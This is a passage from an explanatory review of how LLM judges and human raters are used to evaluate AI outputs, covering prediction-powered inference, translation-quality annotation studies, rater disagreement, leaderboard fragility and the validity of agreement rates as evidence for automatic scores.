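Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, applied PPI to comparisons of translation systems. For each source text, they took the difference between the two systems' human scores and the difference between their metric scores. They then used the human differences to correct the metric differences. They used six WMT datasets from 2022 to 2024 in which people had rated every translation, so the true difference in average human score was known. In each trial, they pretended to have human ratings for only 20 to 200 source texts and metric scores for another 800. They ran 1,000 trials for each pair of systems and each number of ratings.

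Nominal 95% intervals based only on scores from GEMBA, an LLM judge, contained the true difference about 30% of the time. They were very narrow because GEMBA had scored so many translations, and most were centered too far from the true difference to contain it. Corrected intervals contained the true difference close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals from the human ratings alone.

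Gao and colleagues defined a saving ratio to show which metrics are worth using in this way. For each pair of systems, they squared the correlation between the human and metric score differences, then averaged the results over all pairs. A ratio of 0.15 means that using the metric saves about 15% of the human ratings on average. The table shows results for two datasets.

| Dataset | Metric | Correlation with human scores across systems | Saving ratio |
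|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 Chinese–English | COMET-22 | 0.942 | 0.093 |
| | MetricX (trained on 0–100 scores) | 0.984 | 0.064 |
| | BLEU | 0.658 | 0.005 |
| 2023 English–Chinese | CometKiwi | 0.992 | 0.186 |
| | XCOMET-XL | 0.796 | 0.044 |
| | BLEU | 0.764 | 0.003 |

COMET-22 and CometKiwi had the highest saving ratios on their datasets but would save only 9% and 19% of the ratings, respectively. The version of MetricX shown here ranks whole systems almost perfectly but would save only 6%, because the saving from PPI depends on how well a metric predicts people's ratings of individual outputs.

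Metrics also correlate less strongly with human scores when predicting the difference between two systems' scores than when scoring single translations. Averaged over all metrics and pairs of systems in the Chinese–English data, the correlation was 0.34 for single translations but only 0.17 for differences. Even so, rating both systems on the same texts is almost always better. Using different texts for the two systems more than doubled the variance of the human-only estimate in all three 2022 datasets, but raised it by less than a fifth in the two from 2023.

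The usual formulas can produce too many false positives when there are very few human ratings. Gao and colleagues simulated comparisons of two equally good systems, using a metric that correlated at 0.7 with human score differences. With 20 rated texts, the standard test found a significant difference in 10% to 12% of cases, instead of the intended 5%. A permutation test kept the rate close to 5%. This test repeatedly swaps the two systems' scores on randomly chosen texts and counts how often the difference is as large as in the real data.

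### How many human ratings to collect

Before an evaluation starts, its designers have to decide how many outputs people will rate. Kim derived a formula for this. Let n* be the number of human ratings that the evaluation would need without a judge, N the number of outputs that the judge scores, and R² the squared correlation between people's ratings and the ratings predicted from the judge's scores. The number of human ratings needed is

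n = N × (1 − R²) / (N / n* − R²)

With n* = 200, R² = 0.70 and N = 2,000, this gives 65 ratings instead of 200. Increasing N further barely reduces the number, because it can't fall below n* × (1 − R²) = 60.

An R² of 0.70 is optimistic for most of the tasks described so far. R² can't exceed the reliability of the human ratings, so if one rater's reliability is 0.5, evaluators would still have to collect at least 100 of the 200 ratings even with a perfect judge. With an R² of 0.15, closer to what the better translation metrics achieved, the formula gives 173 ratings. Evaluators have to estimate R² from a pilot study, and if they overestimate it, they will collect too few ratings.

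People can rate a larger share of some kinds of output than of others. Suppose the judge predicts human ratings well for half of 1,000 outputs (R² = 0.8) and badly for the other half (R² = 0.3). To match 200 human ratings with as few as possible, people would rate 33 outputs from the first half and 61 from the second, 94 in all. Sampling both halves at the same rate would take about 101 ratings. In Kim's examples, uneven sampling saved as much as 12.9% when the judge was much better on one kind of output than on the other, and little more than 2% when the gap was moderate. The final estimate has to weight the ratings to account for the uneven sampling.

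*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) reports results from product search at Amazon and on a public shopping dataset, measuring the share of the top four search results that were relevant. On the public data, 30 queries with human labels gave a standard error of 4.45 points. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgements of 60,000 queries reduced it to 3.50, about what 48 labelled queries would have given. The judging cost $946, or more than $50 for each labelled query it replaced. But judging 3,000 queries would have reduced the error almost as much for about a twentieth of the cost, because the benefit levelled off at about 100 judged queries for every labelled one.

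Divekar also used the method to rank three versions of a working search system, with 100 human labels that took experts two hours. The uncorrected judge couldn't separate the versions. A later experiment on real customers confirmed the ranking from the corrected scores, and the winning version raised daily sales by about 4%. This is one of the few cases in which someone checked a corrected score against what users did, though a random guess would have ranked the three versions correctly one time in six.

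With very few ratings, the uncorrected metric may still be the better choice. In the earlier example, with a rating standard deviation of 25 points and a metric bias of 2, the human average needed 156 ratings to match the metric. If a correction saves 15% of the ratings, the corrected estimate needs 133. With fewer, it is unbiased but has a larger expected error than the uncorrected metric. PPI estimates the bias anew each time, so it doesn't use what a team may already know about its metric's usual bias.

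Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, propose a method that accepts a little bias in return for less variance. It estimates the failure rate and judge error rates that best fit all the labels, but keeps the error rates within limits. They set those limits from the human-labelled sample, though a team could also use past experience of the judge. The method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of comparable methods. A version that grouped outputs by the judge's confidence had an error up to about 30% lower than the best alternative. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. However, limits set in the wrong place would introduce a bias that more judging can't remove.

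### People revising automatic annotations

In all these methods, people and the judge work separately and a formula combines their scores. People can also start from the automatic result and correct it. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google in *MQM Re-Annotation*, with professional translators who mark errors under the MQM protocol. In re-annotation, a translator sees a translation with errors already marked and can delete, change or add marks. The existing marks came from the same translator, another translator or one of two automatic systems, and the translators weren't told which.

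The table shows what they did with the marks, as percentages of the number of marks they started with.

| | Own marks | Another translator's marks | Automatic marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chinese–English** | | | |
| Deleted | 10.9% | 25.3% | 28.7% |
| Changed | 7.8% | 12.8% | 23.3% |
| Kept | 81.3% | 61.9% | 48.0% |
| Added | 30.1% | 59.2% | 173.8% |
| **English–German** | | | |
| Deleted | 10.2% | 20.9% | 24.9% |
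| Changed | 6.4% | 11.7% | 27.6% |
| Kept | 83.4% | 67.3% | 47.5% |
| Added | 41.0% | 54.6% | 202.1% |

The translators kept fewer than half of the automatic error marks and added about two new ones for each mark they had been given. Even when they checked their own work, they found many errors they had missed the first time. Riley and colleagues think this second chance to find errors is the main benefit of re-annotation.

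Showing that the revised annotations are better is harder, because there is no set of correct annotations to check them against. Riley and colleagues used agreement between separate groups of translators as evidence. When two groups each marked the errors once, their marks overlapped with an F1 of about 0.31 to 0.35. When both groups had revised human annotations, the F1 was 0.36 to 0.39. Riley and colleagues then used these revised annotations as the reference. Translators who had started from automatic marks agreed with the reference better than those who had started from nothing, apart from one tie. They also worked 12% faster for Chinese–English and 2% faster for English–German.

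People may accept errors they would never have made themselves. To test this, Riley and colleagues added false major errors to one document in each language pair. Translators left 12.8% of them unchanged for Chinese–English and 24.8% for English–German. Most translators kept a smaller share than these averages, but one English–German translator kept 78.8%. Less experienced raters might accept more of the false errors.

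This matters if the revised annotations are used for PPI, which measures a judge's bias by comparing its scores with people's ratings. If those people started from the same judge's marks and left some of its mistakes in place, the comparison will not detect them and they will remain in the corrected score. Evaluators who want both methods could use one automatic system for the first marks and an unrelated one as the judge, or have people rate the PPI sample from scratch.

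### Bias that correction can't remove

All these corrections estimate the true human score. They remove the difference between the judge and the raters but keep any bias the raters share, such as a preference for long answers. The 95% coverage that Gao and colleagues found has the same limitation, because they checked the intervals against average human scores, not a separate measure of translation quality.

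Better raters can remove some of this bias. Dorner and colleagues point out that their results apply to any cheap, biased evaluator, including crowd workers. A team could therefore use crowd ratings in place of automatic scores and correct them with a small sample of expert ratings. The theorem still limits how many expert ratings this can save if the crowd is less accurate than the model being evaluated.

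The expensive measurement could be a customer outcome instead of a human rating. The shop could follow up 200 customers and record whether each one had to contact the shop again. The corrected score would then estimate how often answers solve customers' problems, not how raters judge them. Using the judge would probably save less, since a customer's next step depends on much that isn't in the text of the answer.

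## Is disagreement between raters error or information?

A corrected score estimates the average rating that people would give. That average is a sensible target if raters differ because some misread the answers, and the spread around it is then noise. But if raters want different things from an answer, the average may describe nobody's opinion, and the shop's engineers can learn something about their customers from the spread.

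### Why ratings differ, and what averaging removes

Ratings of the same answer differ for several reasons, and averaging more raters deals with only some of them.

| Why ratings differ | Effect of averaging more raters |
|---|---|
| Some raters are stricter or use less of the scale | Removes the difference between systems if strict and lenient raters are spread evenly across them |
| Attention lapses | Removes random slips, but not a general tendency to overlook errors |
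| Some raters know less about the subject | Leaves the mistakes that most of them make |
| Raters can't see the surrounding text or the facts | Leaves whatever the missing context would have revealed |
| The instructions can be read in several ways | Mixes the different readings in unknown proportions |
| Raters value different things | Gives an average preference and hides the split |

Averaging therefore does little to correct some kinds of rater error. If each rater notices only one in five of the mistakes in an output, the average count from a hundred raters will still be only a fifth of the true number.

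Even professional raters can differ widely in strictness. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), six professional translators marked errors in Chinese–English translations, giving more points for worse errors. The most lenient translator averaged 3.50 points per passage and the strictest 6.27, a wider gap than the one between the best human translation (3.43) and the worst machine system (5.85). If the most lenient translator had marked one system and the strictest had marked a different one, the difference in strictness could have outweighed any difference in quality. Freitag and colleagues avoided this by having each translator mark all ten translations of a document.

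### Crowd workers and professionals

The best evidence that much disagreement is error comes from translation, where researchers have given the same texts to raters with different levels of skill. In 2018, Microsoft researchers claimed that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as people did. Their raters were bilingual crowd workers who scored sentences in random order, without seeing the rest of the article.

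In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) had two professional translators and three bilingual researchers without translation training rank the same translations again. The raters read the sentences in order, with the previous and next sentence visible, and ranked the human, Microsoft and Google translations of each one. The professionals put the human translation clearly ahead of Microsoft's, by 2.25 to 1.20 on a scale derived from the rankings. The non-experts put it ahead by only 1.32 to 0.94, a difference that was not statistically significant. The professionals also agreed with each other more, with a kappa of 0.254 against 0.130 for the non-experts.

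Random error in the non-experts' rankings would produce both results, since it lowers agreement and makes good and bad translations look more alike. But with two professionals there is only one pair to compare, and their agreement of 0.254 is still low. The raters' lack of expertise was only part of the problem with Microsoft's claim. Half of the test sentences were originally written in English, and on these the human and machine translations did about equally well. Toral and colleagues also cite a study of the same translations in which raters preferred the human version more strongly when they saw whole documents instead of single sentences.

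Freitag and colleagues made a larger comparison with the output of the 2020 WMT campaign. Their version of the MQM protocol works as follows:

1. A professional translator reads the passage in its document and highlights each error, up to a maximum of five.
2. The translator gives each error a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity.
3. Besides the usual 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one, a minor punctuation error counts 0.1 and a passage too garbled to analyse counts 25.
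4. The passage's score is the average over the translators who marked it, so lower is better.

A passage with one serious mistranslation, one awkward phrase and one misplaced comma would score 6.1. The weight of 5 is partly a choice. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 and kept the one that best combined stable rankings with clear differences between systems.

They also had crowd workers and a separate group of professionals rate the translations from 0 to 6. The table shows how some of the translations ranked under each method. Ranks are out of ten, except in the original Chinese–English ranking, which had nine entries.

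| Translation | Original WMT ratings | Crowd workers, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **English–German** | | | | |
| Human translation B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Human paraphrase | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Tohoku (machine) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| **Chinese–English** | | | | |
| Human translation B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| VolcTrans (machine) | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| THUNLP (machine) | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

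The two middle columns use the same scale, so expertise is the main difference between them. Crowd workers also used much less of the scale. For English–German, their averages for the ten translations ranged from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' ranged from 3.32 to 5.16.

Freitag and colleagues treat MQM as the standard, so a low correlation with it shows that crowd workers differ from professionals, but not that they are wrong. Professionals might prefer the way other professionals write. Still, two facts support the professionals' ratings. Separate groups of professionals ranked the systems almost identically using two different methods, and the original raters for Chinese–English compared each translation with an English reference, so they couldn't check it against the source. For single passages, however, the professionals' ratings from the two methods correlated at only about 0.5.

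MQM hasn't removed disagreement among professionals. Almaghout and colleagues found that Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement coefficient that corrects for chance, was well below 0.667 for MQM scores from three rounds of annotation. That is the usual minimum for drawing tentative conclusions. Annotators also rarely agreed about which passages had no errors, with an F1 of only 0.10. The passages were long, and a dispute over one comma was enough to cause a disagreement.

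### Time and qualifications

A more recent study, *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026), suggests that many human ratings are hasty. It collected new annotations for 497 English passages and eight Russian translations of each, from WMT's 2024 campaign. WMT's annotators had used Error Span Annotation (ESA), in which a rater highlights major and minor errors and then gives a score from 0 to 100. In the new study, in-house evaluators, who were native Russian speakers whose English had been tested, repeated ESA with slightly fuller instructions. Thirteen professional translators, chosen by tests and interviews, used a new protocol called RATE, which has error categories, five levels of severity and separate scores for accuracy and fluency.

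| | WMT annotators, ESA | In-house evaluators, ESA | Professional translators, RATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per passage | 34 seconds | 2.5 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Errors marked per passage | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
| Groups of systems that ESA scores could separate | 2 | 6 | 7 |

The first two groups used nearly the same protocol, so most of the difference between them probably comes from the people and the time they took. The difference between the last two groups is harder to explain, because the translators also used a different protocol and earned twice as much per hour. Popov and colleagues acknowledge they couldn't afford to have the same people use every protocol. Most of these researchers work at Yandex, whose translation system was one of the eight, though it came fourth or lower on most of the scores.

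Annotators who mark more errors aren't necessarily more accurate, since they may be marking things that aren't wrong. Popov and colleagues report that the translators found 90% of the errors WMT's annotators had marked, while WMT's annotators found only 21% of the translators' errors. The 90% is inflated, because the measure gives full credit for any passage in which WMT's annotators marked nothing. The translators' scores also separated the systems far better, which is stronger evidence that their extra marks were valid, since random fault-finding would have made the systems harder to tell apart.

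The study also tests averaging directly. When three in-house evaluators marked every passage, their average scores varied less but still separated the systems into six groups. These averages placed two machine systems, Dubformer and Claude 3.5, ahead of the human translation, but the professionals' combined score placed the human translation level with Dubformer and ahead of Claude.

This difference may come from what the overall scores were meant to measure rather than from the raters' expertise. On accuracy alone, the professionals ranked the three in the same order as the in-house evaluators: Dubformer, Claude 3.5, then the human translation. The human translation moved up because the professionals rated it highest for fluency, which makes up half of their combined score. ESA instructs raters to judge mainly how much of the meaning survives. More raters or better raters would not settle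 how much weight fluency should get.

### Repeating human evaluations

If ratings depend heavily on who gives them, a new panel of raters should often get different results. In the ReproHum project, laboratories repeated parts of published evaluations with new raters, and most reported their results in a series of exercises called ReproNLP. The project usually assigned each experiment to two laboratories, which followed the same instructions and did not discuss the work with each other.

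To measure how far the results agree, the organisers use a version of the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Belz (2021), in *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML*, adapted it for very small samples:

CV* = 100 × (1 + 1 / (4n)) × standard deviation / mean

Here n is the number of results, and the standard deviation also has a correction for small samples. Suppose a system scored 4.71 for readability in the original study and 3.85 in the repetition, on a scale from 1 to 5. The published figures match a calculation that first subtracts 1 from each score so that the scale starts at zero, which gives 3.71 and 2.85. Their mean is 3.28 and their corrected standard deviation is 0.762, so CV* is 100 × 1.125 × 0.762 / 3.28, or about 26. *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2024) classes values up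 to about 10 as good, those from 10 to 30 as medium, and those above 30 as poor.

*The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) lists the 26 sets of evaluations repeated since 2023. Of these, 8 were good, 13 medium and 5 poor, with cut-offs at exactly 10 and 30. The table gives some examples. "Rankings upheld" is the share of system pairs that a repetition put in the same order as the original.

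| What raters judged | Raters in each study | CV* | Rankings upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness of summaries (best and worst of four) | 7 | 1.1 | 6 of 6 |
| Readability of questions and answers | 5 | 25.9 | 3 of 3 |
| Fluency of definitions | 2 | 26.9 | 3 of 3 in both repetitions |
| Coverage of fact-checking explanations | 3 | 28.2 | 3 of 3, then 1 of 3 |
| Factual errors in definitions | 2 | 58.7 | 1 of 3 |
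| Number of repetitions in a text | 2 | 149.7 | 11 of 15 |

Conclusions can stay the same even when CV* is poor. In the fluency study, both new panels gave every system lower scores but kept the systems in the same order, as one would expect from stricter raters. The CV* of 149.7 for counting repetitions is partly a result of the formula. When one study counts no repetitions and the other counts some, CV* is 199.4, whether the second count is 1 or 13. Some systems had original counts of zero, so a tiny absolute difference would have given them the same CV* as a large one.

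The disagreement about factual errors is more worrying, because whether a definition is wrong shouldn't depend on taste. The original raters agreed that 16%, 33% and 67% of three systems' definitions contained errors. For the new raters, the figures were 57%, 51% and 54%. With two raters per study, one careless or unusually strict person can change the result.

The two repetitions of the coverage study disagreed with each other. Loakman and Lin (2024), in *ReproHum #0087-01*, had raters rank three explanations for each of 40 claims, one written by a person and two by models, and the results confirmed the original order. The human explanations ranked best in that repetition, with an average rank of 1.62, but worst in the other, with an average of 2.18. Even if raters had ranked the explanations at random, an average over 40 claims would have a standard error of only about 0.13. Independent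 slips are therefore unlikely to explain a difference of 0.56, and the two panels probably understood "coverage" differently. The original analysis may also have had a problem, since neither laboratory could reproduce the original study's published averages from that study's raw ratings.

Belz and colleagues found that larger panels usually gave more reproducible results. In 13 of the 14 sets with seven or more raters, CV* was below 23. Comparisons between outputs were also more reproducible than separate scores, with an average CV* of 16.35 against 23.06. This makes sense because a strict rater lowers every separate score but still has to pick a winner when comparing outputs. However, the studies differed in many other ways, and some small panels gave very reproducible results.

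### When two votes change the winner

Preference leaderboards use far more raters, but their top places can still be fragile. Chatbot Arena fits the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a score such that the difference between two scores predicts how often one beats the other. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the ranking:

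1. They fitted the scores to all the votes and picked two systems close to each other in the ranking.
2. They estimated how much each vote, including votes on other systems, affected the difference between the two scores.
3. They removed the most influential votes, up to a chosen limit.
4. They fitted the scores again without those votes and checked whether the order had changed.

Removing two votes, or 0.003% of the total, changed which system ranked first in a historical Chatbot Arena dataset. Any change reported by the method used to find these votes is real, though the method may miss others.

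This was a search for the worst case, so losing two random votes might not matter. The result shows that the top two systems were almost tied, but it isn't evidence that the voters made mistakes. If one system beats another by 501 votes to 500, removing two of its wins reverses their order even if every voter was careful. Leaderboards based on LLM judges were, on the whole, no less sensitive to removing a few votes than those based on people.

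The ranking from MT-bench was much more robust, which Huang and colleagues attribute to its expert raters and carefully written questions. Larger differences between its models may be another reason, since it included both GPT-4 and a model with no training in conversation. Huang and colleagues found that sensitivity depends on the gap between scores.

### When more than one rating is right

Some disagreement would remain even if every rater were careful and well informed. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, study cases in which a rater could reasonably give more than one rating. A comment may be toxic in one culture and ordinary banter in another, and a long answer may help a beginner but bore an expert. Most evaluations make raters pick one option, then take the majority's choice as the correct label.

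Forcing raters to choose a single label discards information. A rater who thinks both "toxic" and "not toxic" are defensible must pick one, and the record looks the same as if the rater had been sure. Guerdan and colleagues proved that, even without rater error, nobody can recover the full set of acceptable ratings from forced choices alone. They suggest letting raters select every reasonable option, or adding an option such as "maybe".

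Forcing raters to choose one label can change which LLM judge looks best. Suppose raters would call 40 of 100 comments toxic and 40 harmless, and would accept either label for the other 20. When forced to choose, they label those 20 harmless. Judge X gets all 80 clear cases right but calls the 20 unclear ones toxic. Judge Y gets 10 of the clear cases wrong but calls the unclear ones harmless. Y matches 90 of the forced labels and X only 80, even though raters would accept all 100 of X's labels and only 90 of Y's.

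| | Matches people's forced choice | Gives a label people find acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Judge X | 80% | 100% |
| Judge Y | 90% | 90% |

An evaluator with only the forced choices would pick Judge Y, which makes all the real mistakes.

Guerdan and colleagues looked for this effect with five language models and a public dataset of toxicity ratings. The dataset contained only forced choices, so they had to assume how often a rater who had not chosen "toxic" would also have accepted it. When they assumed a rate of 30%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest on the usual agreement measure but matched people's decisions about whether to block a comment only 55% of the time. Mistral Small matched them 84% of the time, so the judge selected by the usual measure was about 34% worse. When they assumed a rate of zero, Claude matched people's decisions 61% of the time and Mistral only 6%, so Claude was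 the right choice. The final version of the paper covers 11 rating tasks and nine models, and reports that judges selected by the usual method are up to 31% worse than those selected by the alternative.

In their simulations, forcing raters to pick one option often harmed the choice of judge more than careless rating did. Careless ratings lower every judge's measured agreement with the raters, so the ranking of the judges changes little. Forced choices favour whichever judge resolves unclear cases the same way the raters do. Increasing the number of ratings per item from one to three improved the choice of judge more than any other change, but one rating worked as well as three if the task included all the options raters needed.

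### Bias that raters share

Raters can also agree because they all make the same mistake, which leaves no disagreement to study. One example in Freitag's data is a human paraphrase, made by linguists who reworded an existing German translation as freely as they could. Professionals ranked this paraphrase third, above every machine system, but crowd workers ranked it fifth, and it came last in the original ratings. Freitag and colleagues think the less expert raters preferred literal translations because these are easier to check.

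Confident wording can have a similar effect. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2024), Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo instructed language models to answer either more or less assertively. Crowd workers marked the errors in the answers, and the researchers compared these marks with their own, more careful annotations. The crowd workers missed factual errors more often when the answer sounded assertive.

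Suppose that 20% of answers from both versions contain a factual error, and that raters notice 80% of the errors in A's cautious answers but only 60% of those in B's assertive ones. The measured error rates will be 16% for A and 12% for B. With 10,000 answers from each, the standard error of the difference is about half a percentage point, so the shop could be confident that B makes fewer errors when both versions make them equally often.

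If raters miss different errors, it would help to count an error when any one of three raters finds it. The measured rates would then be 19.8% and 18.7%. But this rule also counts every false alarm. When the laboratory that repeated the study of definitions counted an error if either rater reported one, all three systems had an error rate of 78%. And if assertive wording makes every rater miss the same errors, extra raters won't find them under either rule.

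### Ten raters, split six to four

Suppose ten raters compare two replies to a customer whose kettle arrived broken. Reply A offers a refund in one sentence. Reply B apologises at length and then offers the refund. Six raters prefer B and four prefer A.

One explanation is that all ten raters would prefer B if they read carefully, but each picks the wrong reply 40% of the time. Another is that six people like a long apology and four want to get to the refund. The votes are the same in both cases, but the engineers can tell the explanations apart by collecting more votes.

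If ten raters split six to four between two replies, researchers could ask the same raters again two weeks later, with the replies in a different order. If the split comes from random error, each rater has a 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% chance of giving a different answer. About five of the ten will change their vote, although the total may still be close to six to four. If the raters have stable preferences and make mistakes only 5% of the time, each has a 9.5% chance of changing, so about one will.

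Repetition alone can't distinguish a difference in values from a lasting misunderstanding. Perhaps the four who chose A believe that B's refund is smaller, because nobody showed them the shop's refund policy. If so, they will choose A again in two weeks. The engineers should therefore also give the raters more time, the full conversation and the policy.

| Cause of the split | Same raters, same conditions | More time and context |
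|---|---|---|
| Random slips | About five votes change | Moves towards agreement |
| Missing information | Few votes change | Moves towards agreement |
| Different values | Few votes change | Stays near six to four |

If more time reduces the slips from 40% to 10%, the expected split becomes nine to one. A single comparison proves little, because ten raters who each have a 60% chance of choosing B will still split eight to two or wider in B's favour about 17% of the time. The engineers should repeat the test on perhaps 50 pairs of replies with close votes, and check whether the same people vote together. Random slips would put different raters in the minority each time, while people who dislike long apologies should keep voting together.

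It also helps to ask raters about each quality separately, as Popov and colleagues did with accuracy and fluency. If all ten raters agree that B is kinder and A is quicker to read, they perceive the replies the same way and differ only in what they prefer. Adding raters will then make the 60% estimate more precise, but it won't bring it closer to 100%. The engineers should report the figure as the share of raters who prefer B, and check that the raters' tastes resemble those of the shop's customers.

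## Does agreement with human raters show that an automatic score is valid?

Once the shop's engineers have ratings they trust, they can compare a cheaper automatic score with those ratings. Suppose an LLM judge marks several hundred answers as helpful or unhelpful and matches the raters on 85% of them. People usually infer that the judge measures what the raters measure and can replace them. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) describes this kind of comparison as the typical test of a judge's validity.

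*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) concludes that its GPT-4o judge is a reliable proxy for human assessment. On one measure, the judge's scores correlated with people's at 0.748, and people's scores correlated with each other at 0.760.

Such comparisons sometimes measure the judge and the human raters differently. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.301 between a judge's scores and the mean of three raters, and describes this as similar to the raters' agreement with each other. But the mean of three raters is less noisy than one rater. If two single raters correlate at 0.30, a fourth rater of the same quality would correlate with the mean of three at about 0.41, so this judge probably agreed with the raters less than another person would have.

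### Defining the construct before checking the labels

Even a fair comparison does not show whether the human labels measure the right thing. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought this objection into computer science from the social sciences. They distinguish a construct from its operationalisation, the procedure used to measure it.

One of their examples comes from US healthcare, where some programmes offer extra help to the patients who need it most. Need is hard to observe, so the models that select patients predict future costs instead. But patients with poor access to care cost less than equally ill patients with good access. Researchers who studied one model found that Black and white patients with the same predicted costs were not equally healthy, and that only 18% of the patients it selected were Black. Predicting costs more accurately would not have fixed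 this, because cost was the wrong label.

Agreement with another measure of the same construct is called convergent validity. Jacobs and Wallach argue that it is evidence only if the other measure has already been validated. Otherwise, it can give "a false sense of security". For example, two models that both treat arrests as crimes will correlate well, even though both miss crimes that led to no arrest. Similarly, an LLM judge and a panel of crowd workers will agree more often if both overvalue long answers.

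Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, set out the order in which evaluators should work. For the shop, it would look like this:

1. The engineers start with the background concept, which is everything people might mean by a helpful answer.
2. They narrow it to an explicit definition, such as "the answer gives the correct next step, and the customer can follow it without contacting the shop again".
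3. They turn the definition into an instrument, which includes the instructions, the scale and the rule for combining marks.
4. They apply the instrument to a sample of answers and get scores.

The second step is the place to decide whether a long apology makes a reply more helpful, and customer-service staff can take part in it without knowing anything about prompts. If the engineers skip that step, each rater will use their own definition of helpfulness and the judge will use another. Wallach and colleagues also argue that validating an instrument on labelled datasets, as some people say they already do, covers only one very narrow kind of validity.

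The table applies the seven kinds of validity that Jacobs and Wallach describe to a judge of helpfulness.

| Kind of validity | What the shop's engineers could check |
|---|---|
| Face | Do the scores look plausible to staff who handle complaints? |
| Content | Does the rubric cover the whole definition, including whether the refund is correct? |
| Convergent | Do the scores agree with validated ratings of helpfulness? |
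| Discriminant | Do the scores differ enough from measures of length or politeness? |
| Predictive | Do customers who get high-scoring answers contact the shop again less often? |
| Hypothesis | Do scores fall when the assistant can't see the refund policy? |
| Consequential | Does acting on the scores harm anyone, such as customers who write poor English? |

Agreement with raters belongs in the third row. It can't be the only evidence of validity, because if every measure had to agree with one already validated, nobody could validate the first. The evidence in the other rows comes from comparing the scores with the definition or with events outside the evaluation. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, so the engineers don't have to fill in every row before they use a judge.

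Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, make the same argument about LLM judges. Early papers on these judges relied mainly on correlation with existing human ratings, many of which came from studies with vague instructions or undefined criteria. The judges also often received different instructions from the human raters. In SummEval, the raters judged fluency by whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical, scoring five summaries at a time on a scale from 1 to 5. Of three later papers that compared judges with these ratings, one gave the judge a different definition and a scale from 1 to 3, another gave the raters' definition but a scale from 1 to 100, and the third gave no definition.

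A judge's scores can still correlate with the raters' scores under these conditions, because both may reflect the general quality of a summary, as Xiao and colleagues' results suggest. The judge could then look valid for every criterion. Chehbouni and colleagues don't estimate how often this happens, and their literature review is not exhaustive.

### The bias that an agreement rate allows

Even if the engineers have settled on a definition and the raters apply it perfectly, an agreement rate of 85% can hide a large bias, as Dorner and colleagues proved. In the example below, each version answers 100 questions, and the judge matches the raters on 85 of them.

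| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people pass | 70 | 80 |
| Bad answers that the judge passes | 15 | 0 |
| Good answers that the judge fails | 0 | 15 |
| Answers that the judge passes | 85 | 65 |

People put B 10 points ahead, but the judge puts it 20 points behind. In general, if the judge and the raters agree on a share r of answers, the judge's average can be wrong by up to 1 − r in either direction. The gap between two systems' scores can therefore be wrong by up to 2 × (1 − r), which is 30 points when r is 0.85. The judge is certain to rank the systems correctly only if their true scores differ by more than that. Dorner and colleagues calculate that a guarantee would take more than 99% agreement on every model, because leading models often differ by only a few points.

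This is the worst case, and most judges make errors in both directions. If the judge passes 85% of good answers and fails 85% of bad ones for both versions, a true lead of 10 points shrinks to 7 but doesn't reverse. The lead can reverse when the judge's error rates differ between systems, and Fiedler found such a difference for two small models on biology questions. A single agreement rate can't show this difference because it counts good answers that the judge fails together with bad ones that it passes.

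Correlation also ignores the level and spread of the marks. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) tested three judges on questions about images, and all three marked poor answers too high and excellent ones too low. Such a judge could rank answers well and still be useless for deciding whether a system meets a fixed standard.

### Agreement depends on the examples

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-bench and found that 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48. They attribute the difference to chance agreement, but that seems to explain only part of it, because 85% agreement between two equally common options gives a kappa of 0.70. The 85% figure also leaves out comparisons that people called ties. With ties included, Zheng and colleagues reported 66% agreement on MT-bench, where random verdicts would agree 33%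 of the time. That gives a kappa of 0.49, so leaving out the ties probably accounts for more of the difference than chance does.

Agreement with human votes can also fail to separate good judges from mediocre ones. On MT-bench, Llama 3.3 70B matched 84.1% of people's choices and Claude Opus 4.6 matched 84.8%. On JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is objectively correct, Llama matched 66.4% of the labels and Opus matched 95.6%.

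Agreement also depends on which responses are sampled and whether their scores are averaged. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), people and a group of LLM judges rated how guarded models' responses were. Their ratings correlated at 0.60 for single responses and at 0.78 for each model's average. The paper notes that its sample deliberately covered a wide range of scores, which raises such correlations. A judge tested on very good and very bad answers may do much worse on the shop's answers, most of which are acceptable.

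### How a weaker judge can reverse a ranking

Dorner and colleagues describe a worst case, not purely theoretical, in which a fairly accurate judge ranks models better than itself in exactly the wrong order. Suppose the judge's own answers serve as the answer key for 100 yes-or-no questions, and 80 of those answers are right. Models C and D are right on the same 80 questions and also on some that the judge gets wrong.

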